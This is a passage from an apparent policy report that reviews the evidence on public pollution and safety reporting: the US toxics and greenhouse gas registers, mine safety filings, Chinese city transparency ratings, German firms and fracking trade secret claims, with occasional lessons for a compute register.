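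Facilities overreport releases as well as underreport them. NACWA, which represents public wastewater agencies, found industries reporting releases of acids that they had used up neutralising waste water. They should have reported zero, so when such a firm corrects its mistake, the inventory records a large cut. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, looked into seemingly appalling emissions in EPA's public data that had prompted no outcry or enforcement, and found that the figures were false. It is unsettling that nobody had corrected these public figures.

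*Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) used a telephone survey to ask plants with large changes in reported releases what caused them. Changes in plant operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions, according to the summary in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008). This suggests that few of the reductions were only on paper, though the firms themselves supplied the answers. The survey provides little evidence about the inventory's influence, because a plant also releases less when it makes less of its product.

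Koehler and Spengler (2007) also found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. Under-reporting distorts the trend most if it grows over time. If plants hide the same share every year, the percentage fall is still correct, even though every figure is too low.

### Comparing the reports with air monitors

EPA's own air monitors provide a check on the reported releases of some chemicals. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the two and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the concentrations measured in the air. The comparison is rough because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that do not report.

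Another test of the plants' reports can be done without a monitor nearby. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many datasets that span several orders of magnitude begin with a 1, and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Invented or heavily rounded figures often break this pattern. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid broadly fit it, but the plants' own reports for those chemicals did not, which suggests that the plants were not estimating accurately. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, so firms may have had more reason to misreport their releases.

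Later studies give more reason to trust the data. Researchers who applied Benford's law to reported releases and disposal more broadly found the expected pattern and no sign of widespread error or manipulation. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same kind of test around a change in regulation and concluded that reports on lead had become more accurate. However, a digit test cannot catch a firm that halves a true figure, so passing the test is weaker evidence of accuracy than failing it is of inaccuracy.

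The best evidence that the reports track real pollution is their link to infant health. Currie and Schmieder matched reported air releases with birth and death records by county, and found that when a county's releases rose, pregnancies were shorter, birth weights were lower and more infants died. The effects were much larger for chemicals known to harm development than for other chemicals, and for leaks near the ground than for emissions from tall stacks, which travel further before anyone breathes them. Mostly invented figures would not show this pattern. Currie and Schmieder estimate that cuts in three chemicals account for about 3.9% of the fall in infant mortality over the period.

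### The best reading of the evidence

Toxic releases from American factories fell in the 1990s, though probably by less than the reported 43%. The inventory caused some of that fall, but no study supports a particular percentage, and none is likely to without data from before 1987. Air and water law, plant closures and the reporting threshold each account for enough that publicity alone is unlikely to explain most of it.

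Recent scholarship is more sceptical. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, the widest reassessment since 2020, counts the inventory among programmes that have generally failed to meet their informational goals. It argues that such laws produce too much of the wrong kind of information, and that the benefits go mainly to small groups with the skill to analyse it. Its doubts about investors and the general public seem right. It is less convincing about the inventory as a whole, because the strongest results in this literature come from states that acted as intermediaries. These states used the reports to set numerical goals or to translate pounds released into health risk, and could not have done so without them.

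## Greenhouse gas reporting by US power plants and factories

Power plants offer a better test of public reporting than the Toxics Release Inventory because researchers have emissions figures from before the reporting duty began. The US Department of Energy had collected them for years before EPA started its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2010.

Congress funded the programme in an appropriations act for 2008, and EPA issued the rule in October 2009. The programme was mainly meant to gather data for future climate policy, including a carbon price, which had considerable support at the time. That support faded within a year, but reporting remained mandatory.

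A site must report if it emits at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, meaning greenhouse gases that warm the planet as much as that amount of carbon dioxide. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compares the threshold to the energy use of 2,200 homes, or 131 railway wagons of coal. The roughly 8,000 sites that report emit about half of all US greenhouse gases. Suppliers of fuel and industrial gases also report, which brings coverage to between 85% and 90%.

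The rule makes it harder for sites to move in and out of the register than the toxics law does. A site that has started reporting can stop only after its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tons a year for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. The rule also prescribes how to measure emissions, with four tiers of methods for burning fuel. The simplest multiplies the fuel used by a standard factor, and the strictest requires a continuous monitor in the chimney, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000. Larger units must use the higher tiers.

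EPA checks the reports electronically and asks facilities about anomalies, but no outside auditor reviews them. It can fine a firm up to $37,500 for each day of a violation. According to Tomar, it had taken no enforcement action as of January 2023. EPA publishes each facility's figures by name on an interactive map and in spreadsheets. The greenhouse gas pages of its more technical database drew over 100,000 views between January 2013 and June 2020, or about 37 a day.

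### Power plants on either side of the threshold

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses the Energy Department's older figures to follow about 2,000 coal, oil and gas power plants from 2004 to 2018, only some of which had to report to EPA from 2010. It compares how the emission rate, the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour of electricity, changed in plants that had to report and in plants that did not, and attributes the difference between the two changes to the programme. Because the older figures were already public, though scattered and awkward to use, the study tests the effect of a government making existing information prominent.

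Emission rates at reporting plants fell by 7% relative to the others, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour. Other versions of the calculation gave cuts of 4% to 10%. The fall was 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 14% at those owned by S&P 500 companies, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shareholder pressure. The gap between listed and unlisted owners was not statistically significant, but the gap for S&P 500 members was.

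Part of the fall came from coal and oil plants that switched to gas, and some would have switched anyway because gas became cheap over the same years. Yang and colleagues reply that the threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas should not make a coal plant just above it more likely to switch than one just below. That argument applies only to plants close to the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of every size. At the sample's average emission rate, a plant running steadily at about 3 megawatts emits 25,000 tons a year. The non-reporting group must therefore consist mostly of tiny plants and plants that rarely run, while the reporting group contains the big coal stations for which cheap gas mattered most.

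The study's timing is also slightly off, because it counts 2010 as the programme's first year even though the public saw no figures until January 2012.

Yang and colleagues then looked at companies that owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold. Emission rates at these companies' non-reporting plants rose by 25% to 56% compared with plants whose owners did not report at all. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, rounds this range to 25–60%. The 25% and 56% figures come from a regression in logarithms, and converting them exactly gives 28% and 74%. The lower estimate is only weakly significant. Yang and colleagues found no cut in the emission rate across each company's plants taken together, and they conclude that firms moved emissions to plants that did not report them.

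This is leakage, the shift of a reported activity to sites that don't have to report. It suggests that firms expected publication to hurt them. But on the sample's averages, leakage could undo only about a tenth of the cut in emissions. The average company owned 5.4 plants, of which 4 reported. The other 1.4 could emit at most about 35,000 tons a year between them, because any plant above 25,000 tons had to report. The average plant in the sample emitted about 1.2 million tons, so a 7% cut at four of them saves around 340,000 tons.

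The failure to detect a company-level effect may be due to noise. In 93% of the company-level observations, the firm owned at least one reporting plant, leaving only about 50 for comparison. The two estimates were rises of roughly 7% and 17%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The journal version by Yang and colleagues still reports that the plants' cut does not carry over to their owners, but the effect on whole companies is better described as unknown.

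Muller advises making the reporting duty as broad as possible. How much can leak under a threshold depends on how many sites can stay below it and how much activity each can take on. Very little could leak in American power generation, but far more could in an activity that a firm can easily split into many small pieces.

### Factories that study their competitors

Tomar studied factories and other industrial sites, excluding power plants. Most of these sites had never published their emissions, so he compared them with similar sites in Canada, where large emitters had reported since 2004. Between 2010 and 2013, US sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones after EPA published the first data.

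Facilities do not seem to have cut emissions by moving or shrinking production. The cut was concentrated in industries such as cement and paper, which are hard to move abroad. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, although that estimate is not statistically significant when Tomar includes all his control variables. Investment also rose by 2.5% of assets.

Tomar's explanation is benchmarking, in which managers look up competitors' figures to see how their own plant compares. The EPA data suit this because they often include figures for individual boilers or furnaces. A cement plant manager usually has a fair idea of how much cement a local rival sells, and can combine that with the rival's emissions to work out which plant burns more fuel per ton.

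Tomar used the delay in publication to test whether seeing rivals' figures led plants to cut emissions. In 2012 managers could see rivals' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Sites that looked dirtier than their rivals in the 2010 figures cut more in 2012, while the 2011 figures did not predict the cuts. If dirty plants had just been catching up on their own, the more recent figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

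Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. The spread of emissions within an industry narrowed by 20% to 31%. Companies that regularly looked up rivals' financial filings cut emissions about 7% more than others in the larger of two samples, but the difference was not significant in the smaller, more accurately matched sample.

Tomar also found no significant response in the period when US sites had begun to measure and report their emissions but only EPA could see the results. This matters for any law that keeps reports with the regulator, although the test relies on Tomar's estimates of emissions in 2008 and 2009 rather than reported figures.

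Tomar disagrees with Yang and colleagues about who pressured companies to cut emissions. Tomar found no strong evidence that investors, customers or the general public pushed factories to cut, and sites whose owners were not listed on a stock exchange cut more. Sites in states whose senators had voted for climate bills cut about 5% more, so he thinks firms feared new laws. Investors may watch power companies more closely because carbon is a larger part of their business, but neither study tests this.

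### British companies and their annual totals

Since October 2013, British listed companies have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio such as emissions per pound of sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% more than the others, and their gross margins did not change noticeably.

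Each site's emissions were already public, because factories in the EU's carbon market must file verified figures to a central register. The new law only made companies add them up, but the totals are useful because they save shareholders work. Tomar took between 50 and 100 hours to match American sites to the firms that ultimately owned them, which is more time than most shareholders will spend.

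The British figures are better than the American ones in that independent verifiers check them, because companies in the carbon market pay for what they emit. The verifiers checked them the same way before and after 2013. Downar and colleagues also counted each company's sites across Europe, so moving production from a British plant to a French one would not have looked like a cut, though moving it to Asia would have. But 24 companies is a small group, and the carbon market entered a new phase in 2013. Downar and colleagues believe that this affected both groups equally.

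In *Under Pressure?*, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022) criticise studies of this kind for missing emissions that move to sites outside the register, and instead use estimates of companies' worldwide emissions. Companies in the US programme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but their absolute emissions did not fall as much. One weakness of the emissions estimates is that when a company publishes no figures, the data provider models its emissions from its type of business.

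| Study | Who had to report | What became public | Emissions compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | US power plants | Existing site figures, easier to find | 7% lower per MWh at reporting plants, no clear change for whole companies |
| Tomar | US factories and other industrial sites | New site figures | 7.9% lower |
| Downar and colleagues | British listed companies | Company totals of public site figures | About 8% lower |
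| Bauckloh and colleagues | Companies with sites in the US programme | New site figures | Better intensity, no extra cut in absolute emissions |

The studies differ partly because they measure different things. An emission rate can fall while total emissions rise, if the plant or company grows. Figures for a single site leave out emissions that the owner moves elsewhere, which may explain why Bauckloh and colleagues, who count all of a company's emissions, report the least encouraging results. The British companies also paid a carbon price, so cutting emissions to look better in the annual report saved them money.

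Three of the four estimates lie between 7% and 8%, probably by coincidence, because the comparisons are so different. Still, an effect of that size is plausible. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026), a conference paper on rules in 45 countries, finds that disclosure duties lowered emission intensity by 7.5%, and that duties set by governments tended to work better than those set by stock exchanges. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* also gives theoretical support for concern about leakage. In its economic model, disclosure duties are justified because firms ignore the damage they do to others, but the duties also push emissions into other jurisdictions.

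### Which figures a firm can keep secret

Detailed emissions figures help competitors, which is why benchmarking works and why manufacturers objected to the programme. Tomar counted 766 letters to the EPA about the proposed reporting rules for emissions from burning fuel, the largest source. Nearly all came from manufacturers, who wanted to report no more than one figure per site, partly to protect proprietary information. Environmental groups sent seven letters and investors sent none.

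Section 114(c) of the Clean Air Act makes the information that EPA collects under it public, unless a firm shows that publication would reveal trade secrets. But "emission data" stay public even if they reveal trade secrets. EPA's regulations define the term broadly to include the information needed to determine an emission's identity, amount, frequency or concentration, and a general description of the source that lets the public identify the plant.

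In 2011 EPA sorted the items on its greenhouse gas forms into categories and decided, for most of them, whether every firm's data would be public or confidential. Emissions, site names and calculation methods are public. Production figures and raw material use are generally confidential unless they are used to calculate emissions. EPA therefore does not have to judge most confidentiality claims one at a time, as it does for the Toxics Release Inventory.

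The hard category was the numbers that do enter the calculation. The basic equation for burning fuel is:

CO₂ (metric tons) = 0.001 × fuel burned × heat content × emission factor

A plant that burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas emits about 27,200 metric tons of carbon dioxide, based on EPA's standard heat content (0.001026 million British thermal units per cubic foot) and emission factor (53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units). Under the regulation's wording, the amount of fuel burned appears to count as emission data, which must be public, because it is needed to determine the amount of the emission. EPA proposed this reading in 2010. Manufacturers objected that rivals could use the data to work out their output and costs, and EPA postponed collecting these inputs while it looked for a solution.

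Its answer, in a rule of October 2014, was not to collect the sensitive inputs at all. An agency cannot be made to publish what it does not have. EPA built the inputs verification tool into its reporting website instead, and the process runs as follows:

1. The plant measures its fuel, raw materials or carbon content by the method the rule prescribes, and keeps the records.
2. It types these inputs into the tool.
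3. The tool applies the rule's equation to the inputs and calculates the emissions.
4. The tool checks whether the inputs look plausible. If it displays a warning, the plant can correct the number or explain why it is right.
5. EPA receives the emissions figure and a summary of the checks, but does not keep the inputs.
6. The plant saves a file of everything it entered and must hold it for five years. EPA can ask to see it.

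The public gets the emissions data and EPA gets some assurance that the arithmetic is right, without the firm disclosing its production figures. However, the tool cannot detect false but plausible entries, such as a wrong quantity of fuel. To find those, an inspector has to compare the saved file with invoices and meter readings. EPA also gives up the chance to recalculate old reports itself if scientists later correct an emission factor.

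The tool also does not hide an input that outsiders can work out from the reported emissions. In the example above, anyone who knows that the plant burns natural gas and uses the standard factors can divide 27,200 tons by those factors to get the 500 million cubic feet. The input stays secret only if the calculation has at least two unknown inputs, and a copy of the tool for training compute would have to meet the same condition.

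### The attempt to end the programme

EPA began reconsidering the programme in March 2025. EPA (2025) put the cost at $46 million a year for about 5,700 regulated entities outside oil and gas, or roughly $8,000 each. In September 2025 it proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories after reporting year 2024. For the remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, EPA would end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend most other reporting until reporting year 2034.

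EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) argues that no statute requires the agency to collect greenhouse gas data outside the petroleum and gas sector. Congress protected the Toxics Release Inventory's annual reports by statute, but for greenhouse gases it supplied money and left the design to EPA. Because EPA created the program by rule, it says it can also undo it by rule. Oil and gas are different because in 2022 Congress created a methane charge that depends on the reports, though in 2025 it postponed the charge to 2034.

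Numerous industry comments asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. One reason is that states are maintaining or expanding their own reporting rules, so after a federal repeal, a company with plants in several states could have to file several different state forms instead of one federal form. Companies that bury carbon dioxide have a more direct interest, because federal tax rules let them use the programme's monitoring requirements to show that the gas is securely stored, which they must do to claim a tax credit.

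Oil and gas companies defended the programme in public while working to weaken part of it, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026). The article, published by the environmental news site DeSmog, draws on documents that the National Security Archive obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies targeted a revision of the methane rules under President Biden that changed how firms calculate their leaks. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the revision a "major PR headache". An industry consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise four to ten times, while another in 2026 expected an increase of roughly 16%. The gas producer EQT has cited the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

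As with the toxics inventory, a new formula can change the reported figures even if pollution stays the same, though here it would raise them. Edward Maibach, an expert on climate communication quoted in the article, argues that oil and gas executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing all rules would make them look untrustworthy. This reading is cynical, but it fits the documents better than the companies' public letters do.

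In February 2026, EPA moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October. The rule changed nothing else, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The National Association of Manufacturers had asked EPA for a delay, and in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* it puts the number of affected reporting entities at about 8,200.

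EPA has moved faster on the emission limits that the reported data were meant to inform. On 14 September 2026, it repealed most of the 2024 greenhouse gas standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). Neither step changes the plants' duty to report their emissions.

By early December 2026 EPA had not issued a final rule on the reporting programme, so facilities in all 47 categories were still legally required to report. The extension applied to only one year, so reports for 2026 are due on 31 March 2027 unless EPA completes the repeal or grants another delay before then.

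## Three further tests of public reporting: US mines, Chinese cities and German firms

The 24 British companies that Downar and colleagues studied cut their emissions even though their new annual reports contained little that was not already known. More than two-thirds of them already volunteered emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a global scheme. A US law on mine safety provided a similar test at thousands of sites.

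### Mine safety records in financial reports

On 5 April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia then added a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform bill before Congress. The section applies to mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Under the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), their annual and quarterly reports must include serious safety citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. They must also make a separate filing within four business days if an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which removes workers from an area where they could die or suffer serious harm.

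The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published all these records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But it was hard to work out who owned a mine. For example, the Bridger Coal Company runs the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming. Two utilities own Bridger Coal, and one of them belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate.

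Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared two groups of mines: 2,726 whose owners had to comply, and 23,533 whose owners, generally private companies, did not. Between 2002 and 2013, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. They counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept them off work for at least a week, because mines can hide minor injuries more easily. The average mine in the first group had 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. A 13% cut therefore prevents about one serious injury a year for every 530 miners.

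Citations do not seem to have fallen because inspectors were downgrading serious ones, which shareholders would now see, to minor ones, which companies do not have to disclose. Minor citations would then have risen, but they fell too. Christensen and colleagues also checked whether public anger after the disaster had worried listed companies more than private ones. They looked at 2006, when Congress tightened the rules for all mines after an accident at the Sago mine, and found that both groups had responded alike. Listed companies also did not sell their most dangerous mines to private owners any more often than before.

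The improvement came at the expense of productivity, with output per hour worked at coal mines falling by 7.1%. If wages are $25 an hour, miners produce four tons an hour and coal sells for $50 a ton, labour costs are 12.5% of revenue, so the loss is worth about 0.9% of revenue. The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which understates it about eightfold. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

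Christensen and colleagues favour investor pressure as the explanation for how copying public records into another document could make mines safer. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after it reported an imminent danger order, and by about 2% after its first such report. Share prices had not visibly reacted when the orders appeared only on the agency's website. Mutual funds also sold more of their holdings when a company filed a notice than when the order was only online.

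This evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries. Most of the share price results are only weakly significant, and about three-quarters of the companies filed no such notice between 2010 and 2014. Investors could still have made mines safer if managers were trying to avoid a first filing. Another explanation is that senior executives now see the safety record because they must certify the financial reports every quarter. Christensen and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, and they acknowledge this when discussing managers' reputations.

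Either way, it mattered how the records were published. The law totalled scattered records by owner and put them in filings that analysts and journalists already read, which Christensen and colleagues call "the billboards of the financial community". Similarly, US states that turned raw toxics data into reports did more to cut health risks than states that only passed the data on. Putting existing records in financial filings is a cheap way to get more out of a register, but it reaches only companies that file with the SEC. A compute rule that copied this approach would miss privately owned AI developers.

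### Published ratings for Chinese cities

Mine owners were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so a hidden difference between listed and private companies could explain part of the result. In *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned city governments instead of firms.

National rules in China require cities to publish pollution data, inspections and the outcome of complaints, but many publish only part of this information. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-profit, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how much of it they put online, so a city with heavily polluted air can score well if it publishes the bad figures. Researchers took 50 cities that nobody had scored before, paired them by their starting level of transparency, and picked one of each pair at random.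 From 2015 the institute published the scores of those 25 cities and sent them to the cities' environmental bureaus. The researchers scored the other 25 without telling them.

The published scores rose by about seven points in the first year relative to the secret ones. Liu and colleagues then followed both groups until 2020 and found these differences:

- Fine particles in the air (PM2.5) fell by 3.7 micrograms per cubic metre, or 9.6%, in the rated cities relative to the others. Satellite data gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that cities had tampered with their monitors.
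- Factories with automatic monitors in their chimneys broke their emission limits on 37% fewer days, although this estimate is noisy. The improvement came from the worst quarter of factories.
- Local governments carried out about 90% more inspections. The inspection data begin only in 2017, so nobody can check whether the two groups inspected equally often before the experiment.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from officials enforcing the rules harder, perhaps because they expected scrutiny from the public or from Beijing. Residents do not seem to have driven it, since online searches for "haze" and "environmental pollution" did not rise in the rated cities and the improvement was not limited to factories that sell to consumers. Bui similarly concluded that the US toxics inventory worked mostly through state governments.

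The estimate of lives saved is the fall in pollution multiplied by an earlier estimate of how daily deaths respond to particles. This gives about 0.25% fewer deaths, or 2,008 a year in the 25 cities, and 24,350 a year if all of China improved as much. The fall in deaths was calculated rather than observed in the rated cities. The estimate also covers only the short-term effects of dirty air, so in that respect it may be too low.

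The effect on air quality is surprisingly large for a seven-point rise in a transparency score. Industry other than power generation caused 32% of China's fine particles in 2010. If the whole 9.6% fall came from this source, its emissions would have had to drop by about 30%. Officials may have tackled other sources as well, or the estimate may be too high, which can easily happen with 25 cities in each group. Liu and colleagues registered the basic design in advance, but not most of the measures they later used.

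It is also unclear how much of the effect came from transparency itself. The researchers randomised the public rating, and a bureau that learns outsiders are grading it may send out more inspectors whether or not it publishes more data. For a government designing a register, the safest conclusion is that publication works better when someone also publicly checks whether the reports are complete.

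### Factories that moved downstream

Pollution may move from rated cities to other places. Liu and colleagues found no sign that more factories closed in the rated cities, but they could detect closures only among factories that already had monitors. They would have missed a firm that built its next factory elsewhere.

Cao, Liu and Woodhouse (2026), in *Undisclosed Pollution*, looked for this kind of leakage after China's disclosure rules took effect in 2008. They studied 180 counties at provincial borders along 20 major rivers from 2001 to 2015. In the 45 they call downstream counties, a river flows out of the province, so waste dumped there does much of its damage in the next province.

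Seventeen of the downstream counties were in cities that came under the disclosure programme. They gained an average of 2.3 water-polluting firms relative to the other downstream counties, a large increase given that the average county in the study had 2.5. About 1.3 of these were new firms and 0.9 had moved in from other counties. Existing firms did not pollute noticeably more. In counties that were not downstream, disclosure worked as intended, reducing both the number of polluting firms and the amount of waste water. Local governments there also penalised a larger share of firms, but those downstream did not.

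The study's averages give a rough estimate of how much of the reduction was lost to leakage. Waste water rose by about 0.8 million tons a year in each of the 17 downstream counties, or 13 million tons in total. It fell by nearly 0.4 million tons in each of the roughly 52 other counties under the programme, or about 18 million. On these figures, the rise downstream cancelled about 70% of the cut, or a little under half with the study's full set of controls. Both estimates leave out counties away from provincial borders, so they do not describe the country as a whole, but they are far higher than the tenth or so that leakage between American power plants could have undone.

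Cao and colleagues blame the way the figures were published. Cities reported citywide averages, which hid differences between the centre and the border, so officials could improve the published figure by letting polluters settle near the border. They recommend that firms report their pollution, expansions and moves by location. This is a good argument for facility-level reporting, though site figures reveal a move only if the receiving site must also report. A developer can move a training run to another data centre much more easily than a chemical company can move a plant, so gaps in a compute register's coverage would probably let more activity go unreported.

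The relocation study is weaker evidence than the experiment. The disclosure programme began in cities that were already national priorities for pollution control. As Liu and colleagues point out, these cities also received targets and extra resources, which could have pushed factories out without any publicity. Cao and colleagues adjusted for some of this. They also checked firms that do not pollute water, which have no reason to seek out a river border, and found no increase. But the main result rests on 17 counties.

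### German firms in the EU pollutant register

German data on revenues, costs and profits make it possible to study how disclosure affected firms' accounts, which neither Chinese study examined. The firms had to report under the European Pollutant Emission Register, the EU's counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory.

The EU set up the register in 2000 under a 1996 directive on industrial pollution. It covered 50 pollutants released into air and water, and the reporting threshold for each was meant to capture 90% of emissions from large and medium-sized industrial sites. About 9,400 facilities reported their 2001 emissions, but the public did not see them until 2004. Facilities reported a second time for 2004. The EU then replaced the register with the European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register, which has collected reports every year since 2007, covers 91 pollutants and includes waste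 and releases to soil.

Earnhart, Germeshausen and von Graevenitz (2022) tested two opposing predictions in *Effects of Information-Based Regulation on Financial Outcomes*, a paper from the German economic research institute ZEW. Under conventional economics, a new requirement should add costs and lower profits. The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, is that regulation can push firms to find improvements that more than pay for themselves. They matched 65 firms that reported in the first round with 52 similar firms in the same industries that never had to report, and followed them from 1998 to 2016.

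Revenues and costs both rose at the reporting firms, by between 20% and almost 60% according to Earnhart and colleagues, and profits did not change significantly. Converting exactly from logarithms gives rises of 62% to 78% from 2007 onwards. It is hard to believe that filing an emissions form every few years caused increases this large.

The researchers have serious doubts too. The increases became clear only in 2007, three years after publication. By then the EU's carbon market had started, and Germany tightened its limits on large combustion plants that year. The accounts cover only two years before reporting began, too few to show whether the reporting firms were already growing faster. When Earnhart and colleagues compared the reporting firms with all other firms instead of the 52 matched ones, the estimated effect on revenue ranged from a 3% fall to a 9% rise, and no estimate was statistically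 significant. Spending on financial investments also rose at the reporting firms, an odd effect for a pollution register, which suggests that something else set these firms apart.

The finding on profits is not precise enough to be reassuring either. For 2011 to 2016, the estimated effect on profit as a percentage of sales ranges from a fall of more than eight percentage points to a rise of about one, which is consistent with either no harm or serious harm. Downar and colleagues' finding that British companies' gross margins held steady is better evidence that reporting does little financial damage, despite their small sample.

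Earnhart and colleagues could not test whether the register cut pollution, because firms outside it published no emissions to compare. They cite research that found no significant effect of the register's figures on German house prices.

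## Exemptions for trade secrets and security: fracking fluids and stored chemicals

Firms withhold a chemical's name on about one in 10,000 of the forms they file with the US Toxics Release Inventory, but oil and gas companies withhold at least one name on more than four in five of the forms they file about fracking. Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, is the pumping of water, sand and chemicals into a well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock and release oil or gas. People who live near the wells worry mostly about their drinking water.

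The chemicals make up at most 2% of the fluid, but each job uses a very large volume of it. In 2022, the median share of ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, was 0.004%, or about 6,000 pounds per job (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024, *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*).

### State rules and the FracFocus website

In 2005 Congress exempted fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act, which left disclosure mostly to the states. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, count 28 states that required companies to disclose their fracking chemicals, 23 of which directed companies to the website FracFocus. The Ground Water Protection Council, a non-profit, and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, led by state oil and gas regulators, had opened the site in 2011 as a voluntary scheme. Trickey, Hadjimichael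 and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found that 59% of the people on the commission's 2015 membership list belonged to the industry or provided services to it.

The operator of a well files one form per fracking job. The form gives the location, the volume of water and each ingredient's purpose, share of the fluid and CAS number, a unique code for each chemical. Until May 2015 the public could open the forms only one at a time, as PDFs, so people could look up a nearby well but could not easily compare companies.

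The Congressional Research Service (2013) compared 15 state laws on disclosing fracking chemicals and found that fewer than half required companies to post the information on FracFocus. How much detail the public got often depended on how a state protected trade secrets.

In practice, fracking companies decide what counts as a secret. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* reports that there were no uniform criteria and no third party to judge the claims. The Toxics Release Inventory requires a firm to justify each claim and give EPA the chemical's real name, while FracFocus lets it enter "proprietary" in place of the CAS number.

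A neighbour who doubts a company's trade secret claim has little recourse. Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen (2013), in *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, note that public records laws do not apply to FracFocus, so its organisers can refuse any request for more information. Unless the company also filed with the state, the neighbour cannot ask the state for a fuller answer or challenge the claim. Dundon, Abkowitz and Camp, who surveyed state regulators, dispute some of the report's conclusions, including that FracFocus fails as a compliance tool. Regulators know whether the site helps them in their work, but they are not neutral judges because they chose it.

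Operators often cannot fill in the form properly because suppliers mix the products and apply the trade secret label, and operators report what suppliers tell them. The Colorado General Assembly found in *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) that operators and suppliers often lack the information they are supposed to report. The same problem could arise with computing, where a firm that rents chips may not know much about the building that houses them, and the building's owner may not know what the chips are being used for.

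Some chemicals never appear on the form. Companies often copy their ingredient lists from safety data sheets, which manufacturers write to protect workers and which may leave out anything not considered hazardous. *Holes in FracFocus* (2024), from Open-FF, a project that cleans up the FracFocus data, describes a product whose sheet accounts for at most 46% of its mass. Nobody seems to check the entries closely either, since five forms give the code for estradiol, a human hormone, instead of the code for sand.

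### How often operators withhold ingredients

Researchers have measured withholding both as the share of all listed ingredients that companies withhold and as the share of forms with at least one ingredient withheld. EPA (2015) found 11% by the first measure and 70% by the second. These figures are consistent because the median form listed 14 additives. If companies had withheld each additive at random 11% of the time, about 80% of forms would have had at least one withheld.

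Konschnik and Dayalu reviewed 96,449 forms filed between March 2011 and April 2015. According to Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*, companies withheld 16.5% of the chemicals, and the increase in withholding surprised the researchers, who had expected fuller reports once states made disclosure mandatory.

| Count | Period | Ingredients withheld | Forms withholding at least one |
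|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 2011 to 2013 | 11% | 70% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | 2013 to April 2015 | 16.5% | – |
| Trickey and colleagues | 2011 to 2018 | 18% | 89% |
| Underhill and colleagues | 2014 to 2022 | – | 83% |
| Open-FF | All forms to June 2024 | 14% | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Trickey and colleagues also treated mistyped CAS numbers as withheld, while Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims of secrecy.

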